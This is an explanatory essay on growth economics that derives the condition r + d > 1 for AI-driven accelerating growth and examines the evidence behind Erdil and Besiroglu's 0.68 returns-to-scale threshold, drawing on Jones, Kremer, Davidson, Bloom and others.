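# Can diminishing returns block explosive growth? The returns-to-scale threshold near 0.68

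## Why growth could accelerate if machines replace labour

Economic growth is the rise in an economy's output, the value of the goods and services it produces in a year. In the United States, output per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), and many long-range forecasts roughly extend that trend. But in many of the models economists use to explain past growth, growth keeps accelerating once machines can do all the work that people do.

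Diminishing returns could prevent growth from accelerating. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review written at the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that this would happen only if a 1% increase in everything that investment can buy raised output by less than about 0.68%.

### Inputs, returns to scale and ideas

Growth models treat output as the result of combining inputs such as capital (machines, buildings and computers) and labour (people's work). Two economies with the same capital and labour can still produce very different amounts. Economists call the part of output not explained by the quantity of inputs "total factor productivity" (TFP, written A). Growth models mostly use TFP to measure the stock of ideas, but the measure is rough, because TFP also falls when workers and machines end up where they are less productive. Jones points to Italy and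 Spain, where TFP declined for two decades although nobody thinks the stock of ideas shrank.

An accumulable input is one that people can increase by investing output. Capital is the standard example, since part of this year's output is machines that will help produce next year's output. A fixed input is one that investment cannot increase, or increases only slowly. Land is fixed in this sense. Human labour is also fixed in today's rich countries, because although a firm can hire more people, a country does not get more people by growing richer.

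Suppose a factory with 100 workers and 100 machines makes 1,000 computer chips a day. To make 2,000, its owner can build an identical factory with equally good workers. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, which economists call constant returns to scale. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) uses chip-making to show that the owner does not have to double the chip's design, because both factories can use the same one. If engineers also find methods that double what each factory makes from the same inputs, then both inputs and ideas have doubled, and output quadruples to 4,000 chips a day.

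This works because any number of people can use an idea at once, which economists call nonrivalry. In an example from Jones's 2021 paper, a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program they use only once.

Now suppose the owner can double the workers and machines but not the land. The site gets crowded and output falls short of 2,000. The size of the shortfall depends on the returns to scale on accumulable inputs, written d, which is the percentage rise in output when all those inputs rise by 1% while ideas and fixed inputs stay the same. Workers count as accumulable here, as they would if they were AI systems. With d at 0.9, doubling the workers and machines gives about 1,870 chips. With d at 0.68, it gives about 1,600. An economy at Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold would therefore face fairly severe crowding, getting only 60% more output from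 twice as many workers and twice as much capital.

Investment runs into a tighter limit while people do the work. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines handing out more and more good laptops around the world. Output rises at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the next laptop. The feedback loop, in which output is invested in capital that produces more output, then fades.

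### Why steady growth has needed more and more researchers

If capital alone cannot sustain growth, new ideas must, and so far ideas have come from people. In the leading models of the early 1990s, doubling the number of researchers doubled the growth rate of productivity. But the number of researchers rose enormously over the twentieth century, and growth did not speed up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out this conflict and proposed a modified model in which research still drives growth but ideas get harder to find. This model was the starting point for what economists now call semi-endogenous growth.

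Jones's 2004 chapter compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Earlier discoveries can also make later researchers more productive, and the model allows for this. It requires only that, on balance, each further 1% gain in productivity takes more research than the one before.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, or roughly 35% growth a year. According to measurements by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that Jones reports, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, progress would have slowed.

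Steady growth therefore needs a growing number of researchers, and in the long run only a growing population can supply them. Other sources can drive most growth for decades, though. Jones estimated that population growth accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s. Moving a larger fraction of the workforce into research contributed 0.7 points, longer schooling 0.5, a rising share of people in work 0.2, and putting people in jobs that suited them better roughly 0.3. The other four sources cannot rise indefinitely (the share of workers in research cannot exceed 100%, for example), so the model implies that growth will slow unless something else makes up for them. Jones names machines that replace human researchers as one candidate.

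### When more output meant more people

For most of history, population was not a fixed input. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two assumptions. The first is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so better technology soon leads to more people. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so more people means faster technological progress. Together, these imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the rate rises as the population grows, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant.

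Kremer's population estimates fit this roughly, with setbacks such as the Black Death:

| Year | World population (millions) | Annual growth over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. According to Davidson's summary, five such regions rank in exactly the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. Five is a small sample, and Davidson adds that other factors may explain part of the ranking. For example, Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

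The bottom row of the table shows signs of the demographic transition, which began around 1880, when families in the richest countries started having fewer children as incomes rose. This cut the link from output to population, so more output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth likewise rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. A larger population speeds up technology, but people can reproduce only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces population. Incomes then rise past the point where population growth starts to fall, which ends the acceleration in population.

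Extrapolating the earlier trend without that mechanism gives absurd results. Kremer recalls that three electrical engineers did so in 1960, presumably as a joke, and found that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Davidson gives this history substantial weight but lists reasons to doubt it. The ancient figures are very uncertain, and most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution rather than a smooth acceleration over millennia. The more reliable data would also fit a slow jump between 1500 and 1900. Growth may also have stopped accelerating because research returns got worse, rather than because families got smaller. Davidson checked this against several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still followed output, even with research returns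 as poor as those observed. In the same models, the demographic transition would have stopped the acceleration even with much better returns. This favours the demographic explanation, although the models belong to the same family as the one in dispute.

### How AI could restore the loop

In Davidson's deliberately extreme thought experiment, a company announces robots that can do any task a human worker can do, for less money. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and anyone with output to invest can add to the AI part, so labour becomes accumulable again, as it was before 1880. Back then, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. In the thought experiment, the extra output would pay for more AI workers, who would do the research.

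This is also the reply to the objection that electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without making growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a new technology usually doesn't accelerate growth, and they don't expect fusion power to do so even if it became cheap. They treat AI differently because it could replace labour, which matters as much to production as any other input and is the one major input that people cannot increase by spending more. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the review, describes labour as a bottleneck because, without automation, population growth limits economic growth.

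Ideas would still get harder to find, but research effort could now grow along with output. Growth would accelerate if this feedback were strong enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this happens if r + d > 1, where d is the returns to scale and r, the research returns, is the percentage rise in productivity that a 1% rise in research effort eventually brings. They take r to be about 0.32, from work by Bloom and colleagues, so d has to exceed about 0.68.

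All of this assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links, and argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of those tasks. A draft paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), estimates that, within given tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The few tasks left to humans would improve at the slower rate and so could hold back the whole chain. The estimate is preliminary, but the weak-link objection does not depend on the exact gap. If the objection holds, the large gains come late in automation, and the 0.68 threshold applies to an economy at the end of that process rather than partway through.

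### Explosive growth and accelerating growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same definition, but also require output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. China, one of the fastest-growing large economies on record, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018.

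Accelerating growth, also called hyperbolic or superexponential growth, means that the growth rate keeps rising as output rises. The equations imply infinite output at a finite date. Nobody takes that literally, and Davidson argues that a model can be informative over some range and fail outside it, as these would once physical limits constrained output.

An economy can have either kind of growth without the other. In the data that Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC and 0.3% around 1400. That was acceleration, and hardly explosive. Going the other way, Erdil and Besiroglu work through a model in which ideas never improve and returns to scale are exactly constant, so growth settles at a steady rate. The rate is still above 30% if an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000 and the economy invests a fifth of its output. (The cost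 assumes that AI matches the brain's efficiency, by one estimate of the brain's computing power, and leaves out robot bodies.)

This distinction matters in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, which uses the word "explosive" in its passages on 0.68 although the mathematics is about acceleration. A value of d above 0.68 does not guarantee 30% growth, and they allow that the acceleration might be brief and stop well short of that. Growth could also reach 30% for a time with d below 0.68, while the economy is building up its first large stock of AI workers.

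### Is 0.68 a low threshold?

Erdil and Besiroglu remark that the threshold "might be really low", meaning low compared with the evidence on production. In studies of existing firms and industries, the estimated returns to capital and labour together are well above 0.68, so the economy would easily exceed the threshold if AI made labour accumulable and nothing else changed. But land or energy might constrain an automated economy far more than they constrain the present one, and Erdil and Besiroglu say it is unclear how well today's measurements apply to that case.

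The 0.68 threshold is 1 minus the estimated returns to research, r, so measuring factories can't settle whether it is right. If r were 0.5 instead of 0.32, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and an economy with badly crowded land could still accelerate. If r were 0.1, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and an economy with d at 0.85 would fall short, although it comfortably passes Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.68 test.

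## The condition for accelerating growth: r + d > 1

The 0.68 figure comes from a model in which people can use output to build up two things: productive inputs and ideas. Production follows the equation

Y = A · F(machines, AI workers and other accumulable inputs)

where Y is output and A is TFP, the measure of ideas. The function F is homogeneous of degree d, meaning that multiplying every accumulable input by x multiplies F by x^d. The equation leaves out land and other fixed inputs, whose effect is to lower d.

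Inputs grow by whatever amount of output people invest in them. Ideas grow according to the idea production function, which goes back to Jones's 1995 model:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · I^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and I is research effort. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find, and a λ below 1 means people researching at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and β is 3, then once productivity doubles, the same research effort produces an eighth as much growth, so keeping growth constant takes eight times the effort. Research returns, r = λ/β, are then one third.

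Erdil and Besiroglu set I to a fixed share of output because AI does the research in the economy they model. Whether growth accelerates depends only on the ratio of λ to β, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*. The separate values affect how fast it accelerates.

The main papers on this model use the same letter for different quantities. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also uses β for the difficulty of finding ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses it for the effect of capital on research, and Erdil and Besiroglu use it for the returns to capital.

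| | Erdil and Besiroglu | Erdil and colleagues | Trammell and Korinek | Aghion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, returns to more research at one time | λ | λ | ξ | β |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | φ | β | β | 1 − φ |
| d, returns to scale on accumulable inputs | β (d in the appendix) | α | α | α |
| Condition for acceleration | λ/φ + β > 1 | r + α > 1 | ξ/(1 − α) > β | β/[(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1 |

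Every entry in the bottom row rearranges to r + d > 1 when d is below 1. (Aghion and colleagues also allow an exponent on A in the production function, which the table sets to 1 to match the other papers.)

### Deriving the condition

Suppose output grows at a constant rate g. Then:

1. Output growth equals the growth of ideas plus d times the growth of inputs. This follows directly from the production equation.
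2. Inputs also grow at g. Their growth rate is investment divided by the existing stock, and investment is a share of output, so the rate stays constant only if the stock keeps pace with output.
3. Ideas grow at r·g. Rising research effort speeds up the growth of ideas, and the rising difficulty of finding them slows it down. The two effects cancel only if β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of research effort, which is g.

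Putting these together gives g = r·g + d·g, or

(1 − r − d) · g = 0

So either g is zero or r + d is exactly 1. Steady exponential growth is possible only when r + d = 1, unless something outside the loop, such as population, is also growing.

Suppose output rises by 1% and stays there. Investment eventually raises the stock of inputs by 1% and the stock of ideas by r%, which together raise output by (r + d)%. If r is 0.32 and d is 0.9, the original 1% rise leads to a further 1.22% rise, then a still larger one. If d is 0.5 instead, the further rise is only 0.82%, and the rises shrink toward zero.

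Trammell and Korinek reach the same dividing line with a shortcut. If capital stays proportional to output, then output is proportional to A^(1/(1−d)), and so is research effort. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−d) − β)

The growth rate rises as ideas accumulate if the exponent is positive, which again means r + d > 1. But the shortcut overstates the speed, because the capital stock falls behind output when growth accelerates.

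### Growth above, at and below 1

If r + d is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and output becomes infinite at a finite date. If it equals 1, the economy can grow exponentially.

Below 1, output still grows without limit, but only as a power of time. Matching powers of time in the equations for inputs and ideas shows that output approaches t^p, where

p = (d + 1/β) / (1 − r − d)

The growth rate is then p/t, so it halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. p increases as r + d approaches 1, so an economy just below the threshold can grow fast for a long time.

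The prediction of infinite output when r + d exceeds 1 depends on treating the feedback as continuous, but factories take time to build and AI systems take time to train. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each trip round a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, output can't become infinite by any date, however much each trip adds, because only a finite number of trips fit in before then. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, an equation that produces hyperbolic growth in continuous time produces doubly exponential growth (an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially) when every step takes equally long. Ord's subject is AI systems that design their successors, but the argument applies equally to machines that build machines. The threshold is still useful for testing whether the growth rate keeps rising, but the argument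 is one more reason to ignore the date at which output becomes infinite.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's proof

The steady-path argument gives the threshold but doesn't prove that every economy above it accelerates. It leaves open whether an economy that starts with many machines and few ideas, or the reverse, could fail to accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu rule this out in an appendix.

They write the growth rate of output as the sum of a contribution from ideas and a contribution from inputs. Leaving out constants, it is

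A^(−β) · Y^λ + A^(1/d) · Y^(1−1/d)

At a given level of output, the ideas term and the inputs term can't both be small. A larger A makes the ideas term smaller, because new ideas are harder to find. But it makes the inputs term larger, because an economy with better ideas needs fewer machines to produce the same output, so a given investment is a larger fraction of its stock of machines.

The weighted arithmetic-geometric mean inequality makes this precise. For positive numbers a and b, and a weight x between 0 and 1, it states that

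xa + (1 − x)b ≥ a^x · b^(1−x)

Erdil and Besiroglu apply it to the two terms with x = 1/(1 + dβ), the weight at which A cancels out of the right-hand side. What remains is a minimum growth rate that depends only on output:

growth rate of Y ≥ constant × Y^((r + d − 1)/(d + 1/β))

When r + d is above 1, the exponent is positive, so growth must speed up as output rises, whatever mix of machines and ideas the economy started with. The exponent can be small. With d at 0.8 and λ at 1, it implies that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 8%. When r + d is below 1, the inequality doesn't show whether growth speeds up, because the minimum growth rate it gives falls as output rises. Erdil and Besiroglu cover the other direction by noting that the economy can grow exponentially when r + d is exactly 1.

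The proof assumes that people invest constant shares of output in research and in inputs, and keep the different inputs in fixed proportion. This may not be the best way to invest, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that it is enough to show that some feasible rule produces acceleration, unless markets fail badly. People might also save less as they get richer. Trammell and Korinek find that, in an economy where machines can fully replace workers and technology keeps improving, saving would fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people also became steadily less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

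Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix also contains a more general argument, but it is too weak to give the result. It treats ideas as another input and requires all inputs to grow in proportion. If the ordinary inputs have constant returns, doubling both them and A quadruples output. But with r at 0.32, doubling A takes almost nine times as much research, which a fourfold rise in output cannot supply. The argument therefore guarantees accelerating growth only if r is above 0.5, the value at which doubling A takes exactly four times as much research.

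The requirement doesn't hold in the model, because A multiplies whatever the inputs produce. Machines are therefore useful even without a matching quantity of ideas. On the steady path, ideas grow only r times as fast as machines, or about a third as fast.

### How large a share fixed inputs would need

The condition has a simpler form under Cobb-Douglas production, where output is the product of all the inputs, each raised to a constant power. If copying every input, fixed ones included, exactly doubles output, the powers add up to 1. In competitive markets each input also earns a share of income equal to its power. The fixed inputs together then earn 1 − d, and r + d > 1 becomes

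share of fixed inputs < r

Fixed inputs would thus have to account for more than 32% of output to block acceleration.

| Economy | Share of fixed inputs | d | r + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: only capital is accumulable | 65% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| AI takes over half of the fixed share | 32.5% | 0.675 | 0.995 |
| AI takes over all labour, natural resources earn 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.27 |

The model correctly predicts that growth in rich countries is not accelerating today. This is a weak test, because any r below 0.65 gives the same prediction. The sum of 0.67 is also on the high side, because it assumes that research effort rises in proportion to output, whereas a richer country mostly pays its researchers more.

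In the middle row, the economy is almost exactly at the threshold, even though people still do about half of their present work. That row assumes AI has already taken over research completely.

The 5% in the bottom row is from Trammell and Korinek, who put the share of natural resources below that figure and see no sign that it is rising. A fixed input would need more than six times that share to prevent acceleration. This comparison assumes the share stays constant as machines multiply, but it would not if land or energy were hard to replace.

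### Earlier forms of the condition

Kremer's 1993 population model already had this structure. Trammell and Korinek note that their equations with land as a fixed input describe the pre-industrial world if population replaces capital.

Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, worked out a case with no separate stock of ideas, so r is zero and the condition is d > 1. Solow set d at 1.05, which means a 20% rise in capital raises output by a little over 21%. This is so close to constant returns that the difference might be impossible to detect, yet a country that invested a tenth of its output would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

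That date is based on a capital stock worth one year's output. The time until then is proportional to the ratio of capital to output, so it would be 700 years with the US figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use elsewhere in their paper ($70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output).

Aghion and colleagues give the full condition, which includes returns to research. They distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but output is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. The r + d condition applies to Type II. A Type I explosion occurs if machines take over all production, returns are constant, and technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model.

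Aghion and colleagues also show that a Type II explosion does not require complete automation. In their Cobb-Douglas example, d is the fraction of production tasks that machines do, and r is proportional to the fraction of research tasks that machines do. They assume that machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, but also that research returns are much better than Bloom and colleagues measured. If r is 0.32 when research is fully automated, and machines do the same fraction of tasks in both activities, that fraction has to exceed 76% for an explosion. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another than the Cobb-Douglas form assumes, Aghion and colleagues find that machines must do all of them.

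The result is correct, but the proof they printed contains a mistake. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports that Trammell found the error and supplied a valid proof. Jones suspected a cleaner proof existed, and in December 2025 gave the problem to the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced one.

The new proof replaces A with A^β and capital with K^(1−d), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. The outcome then depends on a single number, the "loop gain":

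r / (1 − d)

A 1% rise in ideas eventually raises output by 1/(1 − d)%, once the extra output has been invested in more capital. A 1% rise in output eventually raises ideas by r%. The product, r/(1 − d), is the effect of a full trip round the loop, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. In today's economy it is about 0.49, so each trip has about half the effect of the one before. With all labour automated and natural resources at 5%, it is 6.4. Jones also accounts for wear and tear on machines, which the simpler derivations ignore, and finds that it does not change the threshold.

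Under the same condition, automating research alone may not be enough to accelerate growth. If people still have to make the goods, and machines are a poor substitute for them, adding machines eventually adds almost nothing to output, so d is effectively zero. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 1, which is about three times the estimate for the US economy. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with r at one third, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

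Models of AI systems improving their own software, such as Ord's version of the standard model and the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), also have a threshold of 1. The relevant returns in these models are those to AI research, which may differ greatly from the returns for the economy as a whole.

### Does the result rest on a knife edge?

Solow used this calculation to attack models that explained steady growth by assuming exactly constant returns to capital. He wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to count on returns being exactly constant, because growth fades out if they are slightly lower and output becomes infinite if they are slightly higher.

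In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond makes a similar complaint about the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. He argues that once AI replaces labour, output depends only on inputs that people can accumulate, and explosive growth is "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics" around constant returns.

For the 0.68 result, this puts the threshold in the wrong place. When r is above zero, the threshold for d is below 1. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates whenever d is above 0.68, so it does so at 0.95, 1 and 1.05 alike. The models that Solow criticised also needed a parameter to take one exact value, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu need only r + d to be above 1. If anything, Solow's argument makes constant growth look like the fragile prediction once every input can be accumulated, because it would require r + d to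 equal exactly 1. Today's roughly constant growth doesn't require this, because in the semi-endogenous model a growing population sustains it even though r + d is well below 1.

The objection does apply to Erdil and Besiroglu's other model, in which ideas never improve and growth is steady only because returns are exactly constant. Even there, a small departure from constant returns changes the first few decades very little, though it changes the distant future completely. If d is 0.95 instead of 1, growth slows as capital accumulates, but the capital stock has to grow about a millionfold before its growth rate halves (ignoring wear and tear). With d at 0.8, it has to grow only 32-fold.

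Hammond has a better argument against the 0.32. Hammond expects adding AI workers to run into diminishing returns, much as each additional guest worker adds little in Qatar, where the supply is large, and expects research returns to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. The Qatar example is about d, specifically the effect of adding workers without adding capital and land. β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so r would fall only if they got harder to find at an increasing rate, or if extra researchers got in each other's way more than they do now.

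That could happen. Trammell and Korinek point out that if only a finite number of technologies exist to be discovered, β must eventually rise without bound. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and say that AI might help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Neither paper estimates when this would start to matter.

The idea production function could also be wrong. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which research has a maximum speed, for instance because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. Beyond some point, extra researchers then stop helping, and r + d no longer determines whether growth accelerates. In other models, firms hold back on research because a rival's next invention would make their own obsolete before it paid off. Both kinds of model offer an alternative to Jones's explanation of why more researchers have not led to faster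 growth.

If d is below 1, a limit on how fast research can improve ideas would prevent accelerating growth but still allow fast growth. For example, if ideas can improve by at most 1% a year and d is 0.95, output growth settles at 1%/(1 − 0.95), or 20% a year.

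## Where the figure 0.32 comes from

The figure 0.32 is based on the estimate for the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper also compares research effort with progress in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms.

### From research spending to β

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of TFP divided by the number of researchers. In the growth models of the early 1990s, this ratio is constant.

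They used average TFP growth for each decade since the 1930s. The figures for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon, and the later ones from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau subtracts the contribution of research and development (R&D) from its series, treating R&D as another kind of capital. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) explain that they added it back because research drives TFP growth in their model.

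The measure of research effort starts with investment in "intellectual property products" in the national accounts, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Dividing this investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college gives the number of such people the money could have hired.

Measured this way, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, reproduce the rest of the calculation from the paper's data files. TFP growth fell from 1.82% a year in the 1930s to 1.01% in 2000–2014, so research productivity fell by a factor of

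23 × 1.82 / 1.01 ≈ 41

That is about 5.1% a year. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, since slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. Any error in measuring effort therefore carries over almost fully into the result.

The next step is to get β from the 41-fold fall. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so

β = ln(fall in research productivity) / ln(rise in A)

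The published paper puts β at 3.1. This fits a rise in A of about 3.3-fold, because 3.3 to the power 3.1 is about 41. Research returns are then 1/3.1, or 0.32, and the threshold is 0.68.

A working-paper version with the same title, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), has the same 23-fold and 41-fold changes but a β of 3.4, which would put the threshold at 0.71. A small difference in the growth rate of A could explain the gap. Dividing 5.1% by TFP growth of 1.5% a year gives 3.4, and dividing by 1.65% gives 3.1.

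Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 without estimating it, but the assumption has little effect on r. λ is likely lower, because researchers surely duplicate some of each other's work, and a meta-analysis by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more of them at once. If λ is 0.5, the 23-fold rise in effort counts as only a 4.8-fold rise, so the same TFP growth implies that ideas became harder to find by a smaller factor. β then drops to about 1.8 and r to 0.5/1.8, or 0.28, which raises the threshold only from 0.68 to 0.72.

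The estimate of β is also approximate, because the formula is exact only for growth at a single moment, and Bloom and colleagues applied it to averages over whole decades. Erdil and colleagues advise against this method in general, but find that here it biases β by only a few percent, which would move the threshold by about 0.01.

### Which kind of productivity

Economists write productivity into their models in two ways, and r has a different value in each. Hicks-neutral productivity multiplies the combined output of all inputs, as A does in Y = A · F. Labour-augmenting productivity multiplies only labour, as though each worker had become several workers.

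If labour has an exponent of 0.65 in a Cobb-Douglas production function, a 1% rise in labour-augmenting productivity raises output by only 0.65%. The same research therefore gives an r of 0.32 for Hicks-neutral productivity but 0.32/0.65, or 0.49, for labour-augmenting productivity. Putting 0.49 into the condition r + d > 1 would give a threshold of 0.51, which is far too low.

The Bureau's series is Hicks-neutral, because it measures the growth in output that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. The A in the growth model is also Hicks-neutral, so the figure of 0.32 needs no conversion.

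### Counting effort in researchers or in goods

Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages because paying a scientist twice as much does not produce twice as many ideas.

The choice of wage affects the estimate of β, though. A much larger share of Americans go to college now than in the 1930s, so the average graduate may be less exceptional. If so, graduates' average earnings have risen more slowly than the pay of someone of constant ability, and dividing research spending by them makes research effort appear to grow faster than it did. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth, which they call a coarse adjustment, and β falls to 2.5. When they instead divide research spending by GDP per person, it falls to 2.6.

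They describe these results as broadly similar to their main ones. That is fair for the question in their title, since research productivity still falls by more than 4% a year in both cases. But the threshold differs considerably. A β of 2.5 gives an r of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.60, and a β of 2.6 gives 0.38 and 0.62.

A different problem pushes the threshold up. Research budgets also pay for laboratories, instruments and computers, and dividing the whole budget by wages counts that spending as researchers too. But goods have become cheaper relative to people's time, so the equipment spending has bought more than this measure shows.

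Counting all research effort in goods, by adjusting spending only for inflation, gives a rough upper limit on the effect. With output per person growing by around 2% a year after inflation, research productivity would then have fallen by about 6.4% a year, compared with 4.4% when GDP per person is the deflator. That makes β about 3.8, r about 0.26 and the threshold about 0.74. If research needs both people and equipment, the right threshold is probably between 0.62 and 0.74, a wide range to get from the choice of deflator alone.

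### What an AI researcher costs

Erdil and Besiroglu's model sets research effort equal to a fixed share of output, which is an amount of goods, but the 0.32 describes returns to the number of researchers. The figure can be used in the model only if an AI researcher always costs the same amount of output, so that doubling output doubles the number of AI researchers the economy can fund.

This was never true of human researchers, whose pay rises with output per person. It might not be true of AI researchers either, because new ideas could make them cheaper. Suppose their cost in goods is proportional to A^(−ε), so that ε measures how quickly better technology lowers it. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

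growth rate of A ∝ A^(−(β − λε)) · Y^λ

Ideas then get harder to find at the slower rate β − λε, and research returns, r, become λ/(β − λε). If the cost of an AI researcher halves whenever A doubles, ε is 1. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, r rises from 0.32 to 0.48, which lowers the threshold to 0.52.

If the cost instead falls at a steady rate that doesn't depend on A, the threshold stays at 0.68, but an economy below it can keep growing at a constant rate where its growth would otherwise slow. For example, if AI researchers became 10% cheaper every year and d were 0.5, growth would eventually settle at about 18% a year, although the cost couldn't keep falling that fast forever.

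### A second estimate from the same data

A year after proposing the 0.68 threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu went back to Bloom and colleagues' data with Anson Ho. Their three-author paper first tries the simplest possible method. If TFP and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is just one growth rate divided by the other. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so

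r ≈ 1.41 / 5.15 ≈ 0.27

Erdil and colleagues consider this figure close to 0.32, but it raises the threshold to 0.73. The change of period explains part of the difference, because after 1948 effort grew faster and TFP more slowly than over the whole period since the 1930s. The same division for the longer period would give about 0.38. Bloom and colleagues get a lower number only because their method counts the slowdown in TFP growth as further evidence that ideas got harder to find.

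Erdil and colleagues then use a more careful method. They add random shocks to the idea production function, so that TFP can fall in some years, as it did between 1976 and 1983. They use maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of β and λ that make the observed history most likely. The best fit has a β of 5.42 and a λ of 1.33, which gives an r of 0.245.

To check the estimate's precision, they repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data. In six runs λ came out negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Excluding those runs, the median r is 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 0.14 to 0.36 for r, or 0.64 to 0.86 for the threshold. The distribution has a longer tail towards low values of r, so thresholds well above 0.75 are more plausible than thresholds equally far below it.

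| Estimate | β | r | Threshold (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, working paper | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Bloom and colleagues, published paper | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Published method, wage growth raised by 1 point a year | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Published method, spending divided by GDP per person | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Published method, effort counted in goods (rough calculation) | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
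| Erdil and colleagues, ratio of growth rates | – | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Erdil and colleagues, maximum likelihood | 5.42 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| Erdil and colleagues, maximum likelihood with λ above 0 | – | 0.251 | 0.749 |

The first five rows assume that λ is 1. Nobody seems to have run the maximum likelihood method with the alternative deflators. A slower rise in effort raises r under the simpler methods, so it would probably raise r here too and lower the 0.75 somewhat.

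### Does measured research effort drive TFP at all?

The individual values of β and λ in the maximum likelihood fit are nearly useless. The standard error is about 2.5 for β and more than 0.8 for λ, because TFP and research effort rose together so steadily that their correlation is 0.974.

If research effort and TFP had both grown at constant rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 4 would fit the data exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 2. Telling them apart requires a period when research effort jumped or collapsed and TFP growth reacted, and the US record has little variation of that kind. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are about as informative about the separate parameters as three unrelated observations would be.

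This is much less of a problem for r, since the two combinations in the example have the same ratio. But because of it, Erdil and colleagues can't reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that measured research effort has no effect on TFP. If effort had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimated effect at least this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), and economists usually want that figure below 5%.

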